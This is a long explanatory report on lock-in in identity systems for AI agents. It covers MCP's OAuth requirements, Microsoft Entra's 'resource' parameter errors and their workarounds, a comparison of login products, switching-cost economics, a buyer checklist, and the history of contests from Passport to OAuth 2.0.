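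NIST, the US government's standards agency, joined the Agentic AI Foundation in October as an Associate, so it has no vote there. A startup with fifty employees can pay $10,000 for the right to nominate people for the foundation's committees, which gives it more formal say than NIST. NIST's influence comes mainly from federal agencies that follow its guidance and expect their suppliers to do the same.

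European law regulates the products more directly. The Cyber Resilience Act already affects how MCP's maintainers handle security problems. Anyone who learns that attackers are exploiting a flaw must immediately tell a core or lead maintainer, who then works with the Linux Foundation's coordinator for the Act.

Since September 2025, the EU's Data Act has given customers the right to switch cloud providers with no more than two months' notice. The provider normally has thirty days to complete the move, and from 12 January 2027 it can't charge for switching. An identity system sold as a cloud service appears to fall within the law's broad definition of these services.

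The Data Act lets customers take their data and "digital assets" with them when they switch providers, and its preamble counts settings for security and access rights among those assets. So the manufacturer could probably demand a copy of the rules that let forty sales agents read customer records. Using that copy would be harder, because the Act doesn't require the new cloud to support rules written for Entra, or the distributor to trust the new cloud's tokens. Providers of software services don't have to follow European interoperability standards until the European Commission lists the relevant ones. Until then, they can hand over the export in any common machine-readable format.

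## How products that follow the standard can still lock customers in

Even after exporting its rules, the manufacturer would still have to make its agents work with the new supplier. Customers are locked in when leaving a supplier costs more than staying, even if that supplier is worse or more expensive than the alternatives. A supplier can lock customers in while following published standards, sometimes unintentionally.

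Suppliers have four main ways to lock customers in. A product can leave out features, so that other companies' software works badly with it or not at all. It can add private fields that other software can't use without extra code. The supplier can keep agents' records and access rules in a registry that no other product can load. It can also bundle agent controls into a licence that customers already buy for other reasons.

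Missing features are easy to overlook, because MCP requires several extensions that OAuth itself leaves optional.

### Entra and the "resource" parameter

A well-documented example is Microsoft Entra ID's trouble with the "resource" parameter, which names the service a token is for. MCP has required clients to send this parameter since June 2025 so that a malicious server can't collect tokens meant for another server.

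Entra already had its own way to name the service. Its older login endpoint, v1, read a "resource" parameter. The newer one, v2, works out the service from the scope, the list of permissions the client wants. Suppose the distributor uses Entra to protect its tracker. In 2025, an agent that followed MCP's rules would have opened the employee's browser at an address like this:

```
https://login.microsoftonline.com/TENANT-ID/oauth2/v2.0/authorize
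  ?response_type=code
  &client_id=SUMMARY-AGENT-ID
  &scope=api://TRACKER-ID/post-summary
  &resource=https://tracker.distributor.example
```

OAuth requires servers to ignore parameters they don't recognise, but Entra stopped the login with error AADSTS901002, which means it doesn't support the "resource" parameter. By August 2025 a developer, jozephp, had reported the error in *MCP Inspector OAuth Flow* after a test with the MCP project's own inspection tool, and had asked for a way to leave the parameter out.

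*Add IncludeResourceIndicator option for OAuth and DI client sample* (Varun6578, 2026) offered code in February 2026 for an option to turn off the resource parameter in MCP's C# library. A reviewer objected that turning it off is insecure. An attacker could copy the tracker's public metadata file, imitate the tracker and collect genuine tokens for the real one, which is the attack the parameter is meant to prevent.

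Some software left the parameter out anyway. The developers of Visual Studio Code, Microsoft's own editor, closed a report of the error, explaining that they don't send "resource" to Entra, according to Zuplo's *Resource Indicator Is Missing, or Unknown (invalid_target)*.

Other developers put a translator between the client and Entra. *Working Solution*, a post on the forum of the code editor Cursor, describes one that runs inside the MCP server. The translator deletes the "resource" parameter, rewrites the scope in Entra's format and republishes Entra's settings where Cursor looks for them. It also answers registration requests with a client ID that the developer created by hand. Cursor connected after eight hours of debugging. But the translator removes the protection the reviewer was defending, and the developer now has to maintain login code, which MCP's separation of roles in June 2025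 had largely made unnecessary.

### The mismatch error

Users also ran into a different error, AADSTS9010010. In this case Entra does read "resource", but the value doesn't match the service in the scope. In the request above, "api://TRACKER-ID" and "https://tracker.distributor.example" both refer to the tracker, but Entra compares them as text, so they don't match.

An extra slash can cause the same failure. MCP's TypeScript library adds a slash to any address that has no path, so the agent would send "https://tracker.distributor.example/". The distributor can't register that version, because Entra doesn't allow a registered address to end in a slash. Zuplo cites a report that the added slash caused a failed login when Anthropic's Claude Code tried to connect to Microsoft's own server for its Business Central accounting software.

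In *MS Fabric Remote MCP*, abrxb reported a similar problem connecting Cursor to the MCP server for Fabric, Microsoft's data-analysis service. Cursor's staff replied that several Microsoft servers seemed to have the problem and that some users had gotten around it by using an authorization token instead of an OAuth login. This workaround brings back the stored credentials that OAuth was supposed to replace.

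Using a second login product could make the problem worse. Some companies use Auth0 for their applications and have it send employees to Entra to log in. When Claude Desktop sent Auth0 an address in the "resource" parameter, Auth0 forwarded it to Entra, which didn't recognise the address and refused the login. Auth0 tells administrators to turn on its Resource Parameter Compatibility Profile, which makes Auth0 use the address without forwarding it.

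Accounts of what Entra did in this period conflict. Microsoft's *Agent Identities, Blueprints, and Users* (2026), a set of project notes from May, describes a v2 endpoint that silently ignores the "resource" parameter, although users had reported two errors from it, AADSTS901002 and AADSTS9010010. In July, Zuplo found only the first in Microsoft's list of error codes. Entra's behaviour may have changed over time or depended on the client. A developer who relied on one Microsoft page could have spent a day looking for the fault in the wrong place.

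### What works since September 2026

On 1 September 2026 Microsoft published instructions for protecting an MCP server with Entra, which Entra Diff's *Secure a Model Context Protocol (MCP) server with Microsoft Entra ID* (2026) reproduces. They rely on exact matching. For the tracker, the distributor would do the following, in this order:

1. Set the tracker's Entra registration to use version 2 access tokens. Otherwise Entra won't accept the tracker's web address as its identifier.
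2. Register the exact address that clients connect to. If the tracker has several addresses, register each one.
3. Define the "post-summary" permission in the same registration, so that the scope and the address lead to the same service.
4. Publish the same address in the tracker's metadata file, along with the address of Entra's v2 issuer.

It is safest to use an address with a path, such as "/mcp", because the TypeScript library then has no slash to add. The agent's request would now contain these two lines:

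```
  &scope=https://tracker.distributor.example/mcp/post-summary
  &resource=https://tracker.distributor.example/mcp
```

The two values match, so Entra issues a token that works only at the tracker. If the agent named an attacker's address, Entra would find no match and refuse to issue a token. The exact comparison that caused so many failed logins therefore also protects against this attack, once both sides use the same text.

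Some companies can't switch to version 2 tokens without breaking older programs. The audience of a version 1 token is unpredictable because Entra may use any of the service's registered addresses or its ID number. Microsoft offers a setting that makes Entra always use the ID number. With that setting on, Entra accepts the web address in the registration even with version 1 tokens.

This solves the problem for clients that Entra already knows, but the Summary Agent still needs a client ID. Fox (2026) found in April that Entra supported neither Dynamic Client Registration nor Client ID Metadata Documents. According to Fernando (2026), in *Microsoft’s MCP Server for IT Admins*, Microsoft announced support for metadata documents at its Ignite conference in November. Until the distributor can use them, its administrator has to register each new client by hand. Microsoft's own products create the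 same work. For example, Business Central customers have to register an application themselves before they can connect Claude or ChatGPT, which lack built-in support.

According to the May notes, Entra's public settings also didn't list the PKCE methods it supports, and MCP clients must stop when an authorization server's settings omit them. A client that followed this rule could therefore fail before it sent "resource". The suggested workaround was to publish a corrected copy of the settings.

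Microsoft's client software also had a gap. Copilot Studio doesn't send the "resource" parameter when it connects to an MCP server, according to PropelAuth's *MCP Default Resource*. PropelAuth, which sells login software, rejected these requests until it added a setting that fills in a default address. The setting is safe for a company with one MCP server. With two, the authorization server would have no way to determine which one the agent was trying to reach.

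Other companies' agents had trouble with Microsoft's login system, and Microsoft's agents had trouble with other login systems. A company that bought both its agents and its login system from Microsoft would probably have avoided most of these problems. Missing features can therefore lock customers in even if nobody planned it.

### Support in other login products

Entra was not unusual. Zuplo's *MCP identity provider support* compared seven login products in late July 2026. The table below extends that comparison to two more products, Authlete and Stytch, and to support for metadata documents. A dash means support is unconfirmed.

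| Product | Dynamic Client Registration | Resource indicators | Client ID Metadata Documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Entra ID | No | Yes, if the address exactly matches a registered one | Announced in November 2026 |
| Amazon Cognito | No | No, according to Zuplo | – |
| Keycloak | Yes | No; it ignores the parameter | – |
| Auth0 | Yes, if an administrator turns it on | Partial; needs a setting | – |
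| Ory Hydra | Yes, if an administrator turns it on | No | Proposed documentation, December 2025 |
| Zitadel | No | No | – |
| authentik | No; code in review | No | – |
| Authlete | – | – | Yes, if an administrator turns it on |
| Stytch | – | – | Yes, through its Connected Apps product |

Zuplo listed Entra as not supporting resource indicators. The table instead follows Microsoft's September instructions, which are more recent and come from the company that runs the service. Zuplo's July page on the errors also fits Microsoft's account better, because it describes Entra reading the parameter and comparing it with the scope.

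The evidence for the table's other rows varies. According to Keycloak's own guide, which Zuplo quotes, Keycloak "cannot recognize `resource` parameter". Auth0 confirms on its support site that it treats "resource" as the audience only when the compatibility setting is on. For Cognito, Zuplo cites Amazon's documentation only on registration, so a buyer should test Cognito's support for resource indicators before relying on the table.

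When a server ignores the "resource" parameter, the problem is harder to notice than when it rejects it. With Keycloak, the employee logs in, the agent receives a token and everything seems to have worked, but the token may have the wrong audience. Only the tracker can then detect the error. An administrator can fix this by configuring Keycloak to put the tracker's address in the token whenever a client requests a particular scope. If a client sends Auth0 both "resource" and Auth0's older "audience" parameter, Auth0 uses "audience" to decide which service the token is for.

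A client can't tell in advance which of these it will face, because the standard format authorization servers use to publish their settings has no field for resource indicators.

The last column is changing quickly, and vendors have some excuse for being late. *OAuth Client ID Metadata Document* (Parecki and Smith, 2026), which defines metadata documents, is still an Internet-Draft and was revised on 2 November. Authlete, which sells software for building authorization servers, leaves the feature off until the customer enables it. Stytch offers it as an option in its dashboard. Ory Hydra, an open-source authorization server, lets an administrator disable, allow or require the method, according to documentation submitted by jhickmanit (2025).

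### Old code or strategy?

A suspicious customer might conclude that Microsoft broke other companies' agents on purpose. Microsoft had a commercial reason to do so, it employs one of MCP's core maintainers, and more than fourteen months passed between MCP's requirement and the September instructions.

The timing of the original error suggests that Microsoft didn't create it to obstruct MCP. IBM was already helping users of its Cognos Analytics software with AADSTS901002 by May 2024, six months before MCP existed. It advised them to choose the connection type made for Microsoft's newer login system. Entra had probably been rejecting "resource" to catch programs that sent old-style requests to the new endpoint. When MCP later required the same parameter for a different reason, the old check interfered.

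Keycloak is even stronger evidence that old code is the cause. It is open source and has no agent licences to protect, yet it doesn't read the "resource" parameter either. Ory Hydra, Zitadel and authentik have similar gaps. These products have very different business models, so they probably all lack the feature because few customers needed it before MCP.

The failures also hurt Microsoft. Zuplo found that reports of the mismatch error clustered around Microsoft's own MCP servers for Azure DevOps, Power BI and Fabric, which the company presumably wants people to use. By March 2026 Microsoft had added an MCP mode to its login library for browser programs that requests a token only if the developer supplies "resource". Microsoft's teams seem more likely to have been moving at different speeds than following a coordinated plan.

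Even Anthropic, which created MCP, leaves parts of it out of some of its apps. Microsoft's MCP server for administrators can create users and change settings, but it first shows a person each change through elicitation, an optional MCP feature that lets a server request input from the user. Fernando reports that the server blocks changes through Claude's desktop and web apps because they don't support elicitation. Changes do work through ChatGPT, Visual Studio Code and Claude Code. It is hard to see what Anthropic would gain by leaving the feature out.

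Good evidence of intent would be an internal message showing that a manager held back a finished fix to keep customers from leaving. Outsiders could look for unequal treatment instead, such as Microsoft repairing a fault for Copilot within weeks but leaving it in place for Claude, or offering exact matching only with an Agent 365 licence. Visual Studio Code's exception for Entra is the closest example, since it kept Microsoft's editor working while other clients failed. But the editor's developers explained the exception openly, and any other client could have copied it with the same loss of security.

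Old code is therefore the better explanation for how the problem began. It doesn't fully explain why the repair took so long, because a company can also choose what to fix first. The delay harms customers with broken connections whatever its cause.

### Private fields, registries and bundles

Private fields usually take less work to deal with, but they become a problem when the distributor's code starts to depend on them. Under Microsoft's September instructions, an MCP server checks "tid", the number of the customer's Entra directory, and looks for permissions in "scp" or "roles". The audience is the tracker's ID number in Entra, not its web address.

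If the distributor moved to Keycloak, the tracker would have to expect its own web address as the audience and stop checking for an Entra directory. A developer could make these changes in an afternoon if the checks are all in one place. If thirty services each have their own copy of the checks, the work could take weeks, and a mistake in any copy could let in the wrong caller.

Registries and policies are harder to replace. Forrester's *Agent Control Planes Still Need A Robust Standards Stack* (2026) describes an agent's identity as including its model, tools, permissions, spending limit and rules of behaviour, and finds no mature standard that carries all of these between products. It classes Microsoft's agent registry as a working system inside a proprietary one. Forrester is a research firm that sells advice about this market, but its finding agrees with the three large cloud providers'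 documentation of their own systems.

A customer can't move a rule to another product just by copying its text. The rule for the manufacturer's forty sales agents might refer to an Entra blueprint, a group of employees and a label for confidential data. Another product may have groups but no blueprints, so an administrator would have to decide what the rule should mean there, then test that the agents can still read sales records but nothing else.

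Customers can also end up with these records without choosing to, as KBY Technologies found with Copilot Studio. A company that only wanted to build a few assistants could have hundreds of agents in Microsoft's directory before anyone compared identity products.

There is a reasonable case for such features. Fernando describes a preview of "dynamic permissions", under which an agent starts with no access and gets only the access each task needs. This would reduce the damage from planted instructions, and customers shouldn't have to wait for a standards body to agree on it. But a company that builds its agents around the feature will find it harder to leave unless competitors offer something similar.

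Bundling can lock customers in through pricing, even when rival products are technically compatible. Suppose the manufacturer already pays for Microsoft's larger bundle, which includes Agent 365. A rival offers better agent controls for $10 per employee per month, less than the $15 Microsoft charges for Agent 365 alone. With 2,000 employees, the manufacturer would pay an extra $240,000 a year for the rival's product, unless it could also move to a cheaper Microsoft licence. Without that saving, the rival's controls would have to be worth $240,000 a year more to the manufacturer than Agent 365, despite their lower price.

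Bundles can also save customers money, and products from one supplier often work together with less effort. Like Microsoft, Okta can bundle its products, by adding agent features to its login plans.

### How much a supplier can charge

Economists measure lock-in by what a customer would have to pay to leave. Joseph Farrell and Paul Klemperer reviewed the theory in *Coordination and Lock-In* (2007). In the simplest version of the model, two suppliers sell equally good products. A customer who already uses one will stay as long as its price is no higher than the rival's price plus the cost of switching. If S is the switching cost and the customer plans T years ahead, then:

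```
highest yearly price without losing the customer
    = rival's yearly price + S / T
```

Suppose the manufacturer has 200 agents and moving each one takes 10 hours at $100 an hour. Switching would cost $200,000. Over three years, its present supplier could charge about $66,700 a year more than an equally good rival before the manufacturer would save money by switching. If the rival charged $15 a month for each of 2,000 employees, or $360,000 a year, the present supplier could charge up to about $17.80 a month for each employee.

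The result depends heavily on the assumptions:

| Change to the example | Extra the supplier could charge each year |
|---|---|
| None | $66,700 |
| Shared formats cut the work to 2 hours per agent | $13,300 |
| The company has 400 agents | $133,300 |
| The company plans five years ahead | $40,000 |
| The company discounts future savings by 8% a year | $77,600 |

The first change matters most to the contest over standards. If a common format cut the work from 10 hours to 2, the manufacturer would gain $53,400 a year in bargaining power, even if it moved no agents. Suppliers that already have customers to keep have an interest in preventing that reduction.

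Ten hours is only an illustration, and the real figure could be much higher or lower. Forty agents built from one template might take little longer to move than one. But employees might have to approve each connection again, and the 117 hours of approvals in the earlier example would add $11,700 at the same hourly rate. The formula also leaves out the risk that an agent stops working during the move, which may worry managers more than the labour cost does.

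A supplier also can't always charge the maximum. If it publishes one price for everybody, raising that price to get more from existing customers will also put off new ones. A large customer can negotiate, and a rival that wants the account can offer to pay for the migration.

### Do customers get the money back?

Competition for new customers may return some or all of these gains to customers. If two suppliers each expect to earn an extra $200,000 from the manufacturer after it is locked in, each has a reason to offer a discount of up to $200,000 to win the first contract. In the simplest model, the customer pays less at first and more later, and the total is the same as it would be without switching costs.

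Agent identity has some of the conditions for this kind of lock-in. Microsoft includes basic agent identities with any cloud subscription, and Okta has stopped charging separately for Cross App Access. Both offers could be early bargains of the kind the model predicts, or ordinary pricing for features that cost little to provide.

The reply is weaker when the customer never makes an initial choice. Many companies picked their cloud or login provider years before they had agents, so suppliers didn't compete on agent identity for those contracts. A company whose agents receive an Entra identity automatically may never have compared Microsoft's offer with anyone else's. Buyers also have to foresee the later price, which is hard when they don't know how many agents they will have in three years.

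Even if the discounts match the later charges, customers can still end up with worse security, as when a manufacturer keeps a worse product to avoid a $200,000 migration. Farrell and Klemperer accept that competition for new customers can be fierce, but conclude that incompatible products more often weaken competition overall and help established suppliers. That outcome seems more likely here, because the largest suppliers already have the customers.

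### What to check before signing

A buyer can test most of this during a trial, before it has many agents to move:

- Connect an agent from another company to a service behind the new login system. Complete a login with "resource", decode the token and check its audience. Then present the token to a second service, which should refuse it.
- Ask how a client the supplier has never seen gets an ID, and whether that method is available now, on by default and part of the licence on offer. An announcement at a conference doesn't help an administrator who has to connect the client next week.
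- List the fields in a real token that the company's own services will depend on. Keep the code that checks them in one shared library, so that a later move means changing it once.
- Export ten agents with their permissions and rules, and try to recreate them in a competitor's trial version. Record the hours, because that figure can replace the ten hours in the example above.
- Use the company's own domain for client IDs and workload names wherever the product allows it. A new supplier can't issue names under the old supplier's domain.
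- Find out which controls stop working if the company drops a licence, and whether rules that block agents stay in force.
- Ask for a limit on price rises at renewal that also covers agents added later, and for help with migration at the end of the contract.

For the first check, Zuplo suggests a quicker preliminary test. The developer sends two token requests with a made-up login code, one with "resource" and one without. If only the request with "resource" gets an error about the resource, the server read the value and rejected it. If both get the same error about the code, the server may have accepted the value, ignored it or not reached it yet, so the developer has to complete a login to find out.

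A small company may not have the staff to run all of these tests. The trial export is probably the most useful, because it shows the company what leaving would cost while the supplier still has a reason to negotiate. At the rates in the example, moving ten agents would cost $10,000.

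## What happened in earlier contests over identity standards

Companies have competed over login standards since the late 1990s, and the company behind the winning standard often hasn't kept the customers. Microsoft lost two of these contests but still runs the login systems of many businesses.

### Why one standard tends to win

A login standard becomes more useful to a company as more of its partners adopt it, which economists call a network effect. Suppose standard A is worth 6 points to a company by itself and standard B is worth 4. Each gains another point for every 10 percentage points of companies that use it:

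| Share of companies using B | Value of A | Value of B |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 16 | 4 |
| 50% | 11 | 9 |
| 60% | 10 | 10 |
| 70% | 9 | 11 |
| 100% | 6 | 14 |

Once B's share passes 60%, a company using B would lose by moving to A, and a company choosing for the first time would pick B, even though A is better. If everybody ends up with B, each company gets 14 points instead of the 16 it would get if everybody used A, but the first company to switch to A would get only 6.

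Michael Katz and Carl Shapiro showed in *Network Externalities, Competition, and Compatibility* (1985) that a standard can win because most buyers expect it to and therefore choose it. They also found that firms with large networks tend to resist compatibility, while firms with small ones tend to favour it. In the same year, Joseph Farrell and Garth Saloner explained in *Standardization, Compatibility, and Innovation* how an industry can stay with a worse standard because no company knows whether the others would follow it to a better one.

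Shapiro and Hal Varian turned this theory into business advice in *Information Rules* (1999). They advised a company to find allies early and persuade customers that it will win. Okta's list of early adopters for Cross App Access fits that advice well.

The model assumes that a company has to choose one standard. Suppose instead that translation software lets it keep 90% of the benefit of its partners when they use the other standard. A company that left B when everybody else used it would then get 6 points for A plus 9 for its partners. That total of 15 is more than the 14 it would get by staying, so B's wide use would no longer keep companies from leaving. Login products often support several standards, which may be why single standards have won less completely in identity contests than the simple model predicts.

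### Passport and the Liberty Alliance

Microsoft launched Passport in 1999 as a single login for the whole web. A shopper at a participating site typed a password on Microsoft's login page, and Microsoft sent the shopper back with an encrypted record of who they were. ESJ's *The Identity Wars*, a 2002 comparison, put Passport at 200 million accounts. People got one when they registered with Microsoft's Hotmail or MSN. Microsoft kept all the identity data, and no other company could run a Passport service. Websites paid for both the development kit and access to the service.

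Sun Microsystems and other companies founded the Liberty Alliance in September 2001 to write an open alternative. In its design, known as federation, each company kept its own customer records and accepted logins from partners it trusted. An airline's customer could then book a hotel without logging in again or involving Microsoft. AOL, another member, had about 30 million accounts in its own new login service. This fit Katz and Shapiro's prediction that the largest network would stay separate while smaller ones sought compatibility.

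In the Liberty Alliance's early years, even Jonathan Schwartz, who ran Sun's software business, told eWeek that Liberty could not compete with Passport on Windows. He hoped that a popular device without Microsoft software, such as a smartphone, would give Liberty a chance. Other members thought Sun was giving up too easily. Justin Taylor of Novell considered Liberty the stronger choice for large organisations. Deepak Taneja of the security company Netegrity called Passport a "huge failure" that had gained its users only by making registration compulsory.

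Taneja had identified the weakness in the figure of 200 million. A login service needs websites as well as users, and someone who opened a Passport account to read email might never use it to shop online. Large retailers already had millions of customers, and joining Passport would have put Microsoft between them and those customers. ESJ judged that Passport suited newer and smaller businesses, while Liberty suited established ones that could wait.

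Security problems made Passport harder to sell. In 2002 the US Federal Trade Commission accused Microsoft of overstating how secure Passport was, and Microsoft settled. eBay, one of the largest sites to accept Passport logins, dropped them in early 2005. *Microsoft Moving From Passport to InfoCard*, an InternetNews article from that year, described Passport as "all but defunct". Its planned replacement, InfoCard, was meant to let users choose who stored their information and to work with other companies' systems. Microsoft abandoned InfoCard too, in 2011.

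Liberty's approach won the contest over the format. The Alliance gave its login specifications to OASIS, an industry standards body, which built them into version 2.0 of SAML in 2005. Consumers rarely saw a Liberty login, however, and Microsoft kept its Passport users. It renamed the accounts and still uses their successors for Outlook and Xbox. The companies that profited most from Liberty's ideas sold federation software to employers. Schwartz was half right about smartphones, which weakened Microsoft's position in consumer logins but benefited Apple and Google rather than Liberty.

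### SAML and WS-Federation

The contest then moved to employers, who wanted single sign-on to their suppliers' websites. SAML (Security Assertion Markup Language) defined a signed statement and a set of messages for exchanging it between employer and supplier. In July 2003, Microsoft, IBM, BEA, RSA Security and VeriSign published a competing specification, WS-Federation.

The two were similar in use. If the manufacturer's employee opened the distributor's tracker, the tracker would send the browser to the manufacturer's login system at an address like one of these:

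```
SAML 2.0:
https://login.manufacturer.example/saml
  ?SAMLRequest=...

WS-Federation:
https://login.manufacturer.example/wsfed
  ?wa=wsignin1.0
  &wtrealm=https://tracker.distributor.example
```

SAML puts the tracker's name inside the encoded "SAMLRequest", while WS-Federation puts it in "wtrealm". Either way, the browser comes back with a signed statement about the employee. WS-Federation left the format of that statement open, so its messages could even carry a SAML statement.

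SAML had an early lead in a tiny market. Cover Pages (2004), a site that followed such standards, relayed an analyst's count of about 200 organisations introducing federated login, mostly with SAML. In May 2004, Microsoft and six identity vendors demonstrated that their products could work together using WS-Federation, but this didn't commit the vendors to WS-Federation alone. One of them, Ping Identity, had also founded an open-source project that covered SAML, Liberty and WS-Federation.

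IBM, Microsoft's main ally, joined the Liberty Alliance in October 2004 and took a seat on its board. Microsoft told eWeek that it had no plans to follow (Taft, 2004, *Microsoft Says No to Liberty Alliance*). Eric Newcomer of the software company Iona thought the industry might end up with two solutions, one built on Active Directory, Microsoft's directory of employees and computers, and the other on Liberty. Sun and Microsoft had promised to align their identity systems as part of an antitrust settlement.

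WS-Federation's backers took it to OASIS in March 2007, with statements of support from 23 companies. Tech Monitor doubted that customers would have to choose between WS-Federation and SAML, because they already used too many different login systems for any vendor to support only one. Oracle, a vocal supporter of SAML, already supported both. Microsoft accepted SAML's signed statements but not the SAML 2.0 messages for exchanging them, so a customer could see "SAML" in Microsoft's product description and still be unable to connect a SAML service.

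Microsoft closed that gap in 2010, when version 2.0 of its federation software added the SAML 2.0 messages. WS-Federation had become an official OASIS standard the year before, but SAML had a larger following among service providers and became the usual choice for logging in to business software from other companies.

Microsoft was on the losing side of the format contest in 2004, but SAML's win did it little harm, and it still profited. Its federation software came with Windows Server, and its customers already kept their employees' records in Active Directory. Microsoft's support for SAML let them reach more services without moving those records. SAML also helped new companies enter the market. Okta, founded in 2009, profited from a login service that worked with any application that accepted SAML. It could sell the service even to companies that kept Active Directory.

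### Microsoft's addition to Kerberos

Kerberos shows how a company can gain an advantage inside a standard that it didn't write. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology developed it in the 1980s so that people could use several computers on a network without sending their password to each one. A user logs in to a central server, which issues an encrypted ticket for each service they need. Each service, such as a file server, checks its ticket with a secret it shares with the central server.

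The Kerberos standard includes a field for authorization data, but leaves its contents to whoever uses it. When Microsoft adopted Kerberos in Windows 2000, it filled this field with the employee's Windows account number and groups. A simplified ticket might contain this:

```
client:      employee@MANUFACTURER.EXAMPLE
service:     file-server
expires:     17:00
authorization-data:
  user:      S-1-5-21-...-1104
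  groups:    sales, all-staff
  signed by: the central login server
```

This was a sensible use of the field, and the standard allowed it. With the groups in the ticket, the file server did not have to consult the directory to decide whether the employee could open the sales folder.

But Microsoft didn't at first publish the layout of the data. A company could run MIT's free Kerberos server, but its tickets would identify the employee correctly and lack the group data that a Windows file server expected. Administrators could match each Unix user to an account in a Windows domain, but they still needed a Microsoft server. Unix computers had less trouble with Microsoft's server, because they could log in to it and ignore the extra data. It was therefore easier to add Windows to a network of other systems than to replace the Windows server with another product.

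In April 2000 Microsoft published the layout under a licence that treated it as a trade secret. Readers could study it for security analysis but not use it to build a compatible product. When people posted the document on the technology site Slashdot, Microsoft demanded its removal under US copyright law. The dispute damaged Microsoft's claims to openness elsewhere. ESJ described Passport, which used Kerberos, as only "sort of open" because Microsoft had altered the standard to favour its own service.

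The developers most affected were those of Samba, an open-source project that lets Linux and Unix computers do the work of Windows servers. They had to work out much of Microsoft's design by watching network traffic. After a complaint by Sun, the European Commission ruled in March 2004 that Microsoft had abused its dominant position, fined it €497 million and ordered it to give competitors the information they needed to work with Windows. A European court upheld the main parts of that decision in September 2007. Three months later, a non-profit acting for Samba obtained this information for a single payment of €10,000.

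Samba released a replacement for Active Directory, Microsoft's central login server, in December 2012, almost thirteen years after Windows 2000. By then Active Directory was the normal choice in large companies, and replacing it meant moving every account, computer and access rule. Kerberos had become the standard format, and most of the customers who used it were Microsoft's. Customers still benefited from the ruling, because the documents helped other products work with their existing Windows networks.

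Entra's extra token fields are a milder case, since Microsoft documents them publicly.

### OpenID loses to a Facebook button

OpenID began in 2005 as an open protocol for logging in to any website with an account from another. A user typed a web address, such as employee.example.org, and the site followed that address to the user's login provider. The site didn't have to register with the provider first. MCP's Client ID Metadata Documents identify programs by web address in much the same way.

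OpenID 2.0 came out in December 2007. At the end of 2009, the OpenID Foundation counted more than a billion accounts that could use it. Like Passport's 200 million, this figure was a poor measure of actual use, because Yahoo and Google had turned on OpenID for their users, many of whom had never heard of it. Typing a web address to log in confused people, and websites that added a button for each provider to make it easier soon had a long row of logos.

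Facebook opened its competing login to websites in December 2008. When a user clicked a button, the website received the user's name and, with permission, a list of friends. That was more useful to most sites than an unfamiliar web address. The login worked only with Facebook accounts, but this mattered little to sites that wanted more visitors.

The software maker 37signals dropped OpenID in 2011, complaining that it burdened customer support, and Google ended its support for OpenID 2.0 in April 2015. OpenID was an open standard with far more accounts, but it had lost to Facebook's product, which people understood. Facebook gained customers and could see what they did on other sites, while websites gained easier registrations.

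### Eran Hammer and OAuth 2.0

By then Facebook had moved its login to an early draft of OAuth 2.0. Eran Hammer, the draft's lead editor, was becoming convinced that the standard would fail. In January 2012 he proposed adding a warning to the standard that it was likely to produce many implementations that could not work together.

Justin Richer of the research organisation MITRE found this warning overdramatic and wanted to refer readers to companion documents that would fill the gaps. Hammer replied that those documents wouldn't be enough, and that developers were already frustrated when they tried to reuse code with another provider. Phil Hunt of Oracle expected client libraries to separate the OAuth code from the code for each service, and thought "fuzzy interoperability" was acceptable for now (Hunt, 2012). The published standard kept the warning.

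Hammer resigned in June, after three years and more than two dozen drafts. In a July post, Hammer (2012) wrote, "With very little effort, pretty much anything can be called OAuth 2.0 compliant." He listed what the group had failed to settle: OAuth 2.0 didn't require a particular type of token, a particular way for clients to authenticate themselves, or an expiry for tokens. It also dropped the signatures that OAuth 1.0 had used to protect each request.

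Facebook's login followed draft 12 of the standard, which was about a year and a half old. Hammer saw no reason for Facebook to update it, since the new code still wouldn't work with another provider. Facebook separated the permissions in a request with commas, while the finished standard uses spaces. A developer who wanted to add Google's login had to read another manual and write more code.

Hammer blamed the large software companies in the working group. They wanted a flexible framework that would fit their existing products, and some hoped to sell customisation. The web developers who had created OAuth 1.0 wanted a short protocol with few choices, but most had left the group by its second year.

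Hannes Tschofenig, the group's co-chair, didn't accept this account. Tschofenig (2012) said the editor had stepped down because the group disagreed with some design decisions, as happened in other groups. Dale Worley of the telephone-equipment maker Avaya thought Hammer had a point about who took part in the standards work. In a message that Bray (2012) quotes, Worley complained that companies selling products dominated this work at the IETF, rather than the people who would use the standards in operation. Tschofenig answered that most developers would rather use a library than help design a protocol, which is probably true but doesn't settle whose needs the library should serve.

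Other defenders pointed out that OAuth 2.0 already worked. Bray (2012), in *Oauth2 dead*, wrote as a Google employee, at a time when a growing share of the company's programming interfaces accepted only OAuth 2.0. Bray doubted that the same code would work with both Google and Facebook, but didn't think this made OAuth a failure. James Roper, a reader, replied that Google was a poor test because developers would write software for whatever protocol it chose, while a startup needed one that already worked with everybody's code.

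The Register's *OAuth 2.0 standard editor quits, takes name off spec* quotes Joe Gregorio, who had built client libraries for both versions of OAuth and found 2.0 much easier. Forrester's *Identity Protocol Gut Check* argued that the flexibility Hammer disliked had let other groups build new standards on OAuth. Its writer led one of those groups, User-Managed Access, and so had direct experience of the issue but also a stake in it.

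Both sides were largely right. OAuth 2.0 was widely adopted, as Hammer had predicted it would be for lack of alternatives. Three years later, Parecki (2015) found in *So you implemented an OAuth 2.0 API* that most implementations still could not work together, though they were similar enough that developers had few new ideas to learn.

Incompatibility did little harm to the large providers, because Google and Facebook had so many users that developers put up with writing separate code for each. The differences burdened developers and small services, and sellers of login software made money by hiding them. Hammer's case on security was stronger than the group's reply suggested. Many of OAuth's later additions, from PKCE to tokens bound to a key, restored protection that the original text had left out or made optional.

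### OpenID Connect narrows the choices

OAuth 2.0 didn't define how to log a person in, but websites used it for that. A site would receive an access token, use it to request the user's name from Facebook, and treat the response as proof that the user was present. If a user gave a token for their account to a game with a dishonest owner, the owner could present it to a careless shop. The shop would use the token to look up the user's name, then log the game's owner in as that user.

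OpenID Connect, finished in February 2014, prevents this with an ID token that must identify its audience, the app it was issued for. The shop would see that the token was issued for the game and refuse the login. OpenID Connect also fixed the token's format and standardized how to request basic details about the user, so each provider had much less to invent. Vendors could show that they had followed the rules by getting certified through the OpenID Foundation.

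OpenID Connect became the common login format, which OpenID 2.0 had failed to do, with Google and Microsoft among its supporters. But a common format didn't let users move their accounts between providers. A website could add another login provider with little new code, but someone who had signed up everywhere with a Google account still depended on Google. The providers with the most accounts kept them, and identity vendors such as Okta and Ping Identity gained a second format, alongside SAML, for connecting to every application.

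OpenID Connect also grew. Hammer had complained in 2012 that a simple proposal had already become almost a dozen specifications. Jones and Dzhuvinov (2025), in *The Cambrian Explosion of OAuth and OpenID Specifications*, counted 13 for OpenID Connect and 31 for OAuth, out of 101 related documents that were finished or nearly so. They attribute the growth partly to OAuth's rule that software must ignore parameters it doesn't recognise, which lets anyone add a feature without breaking old software.

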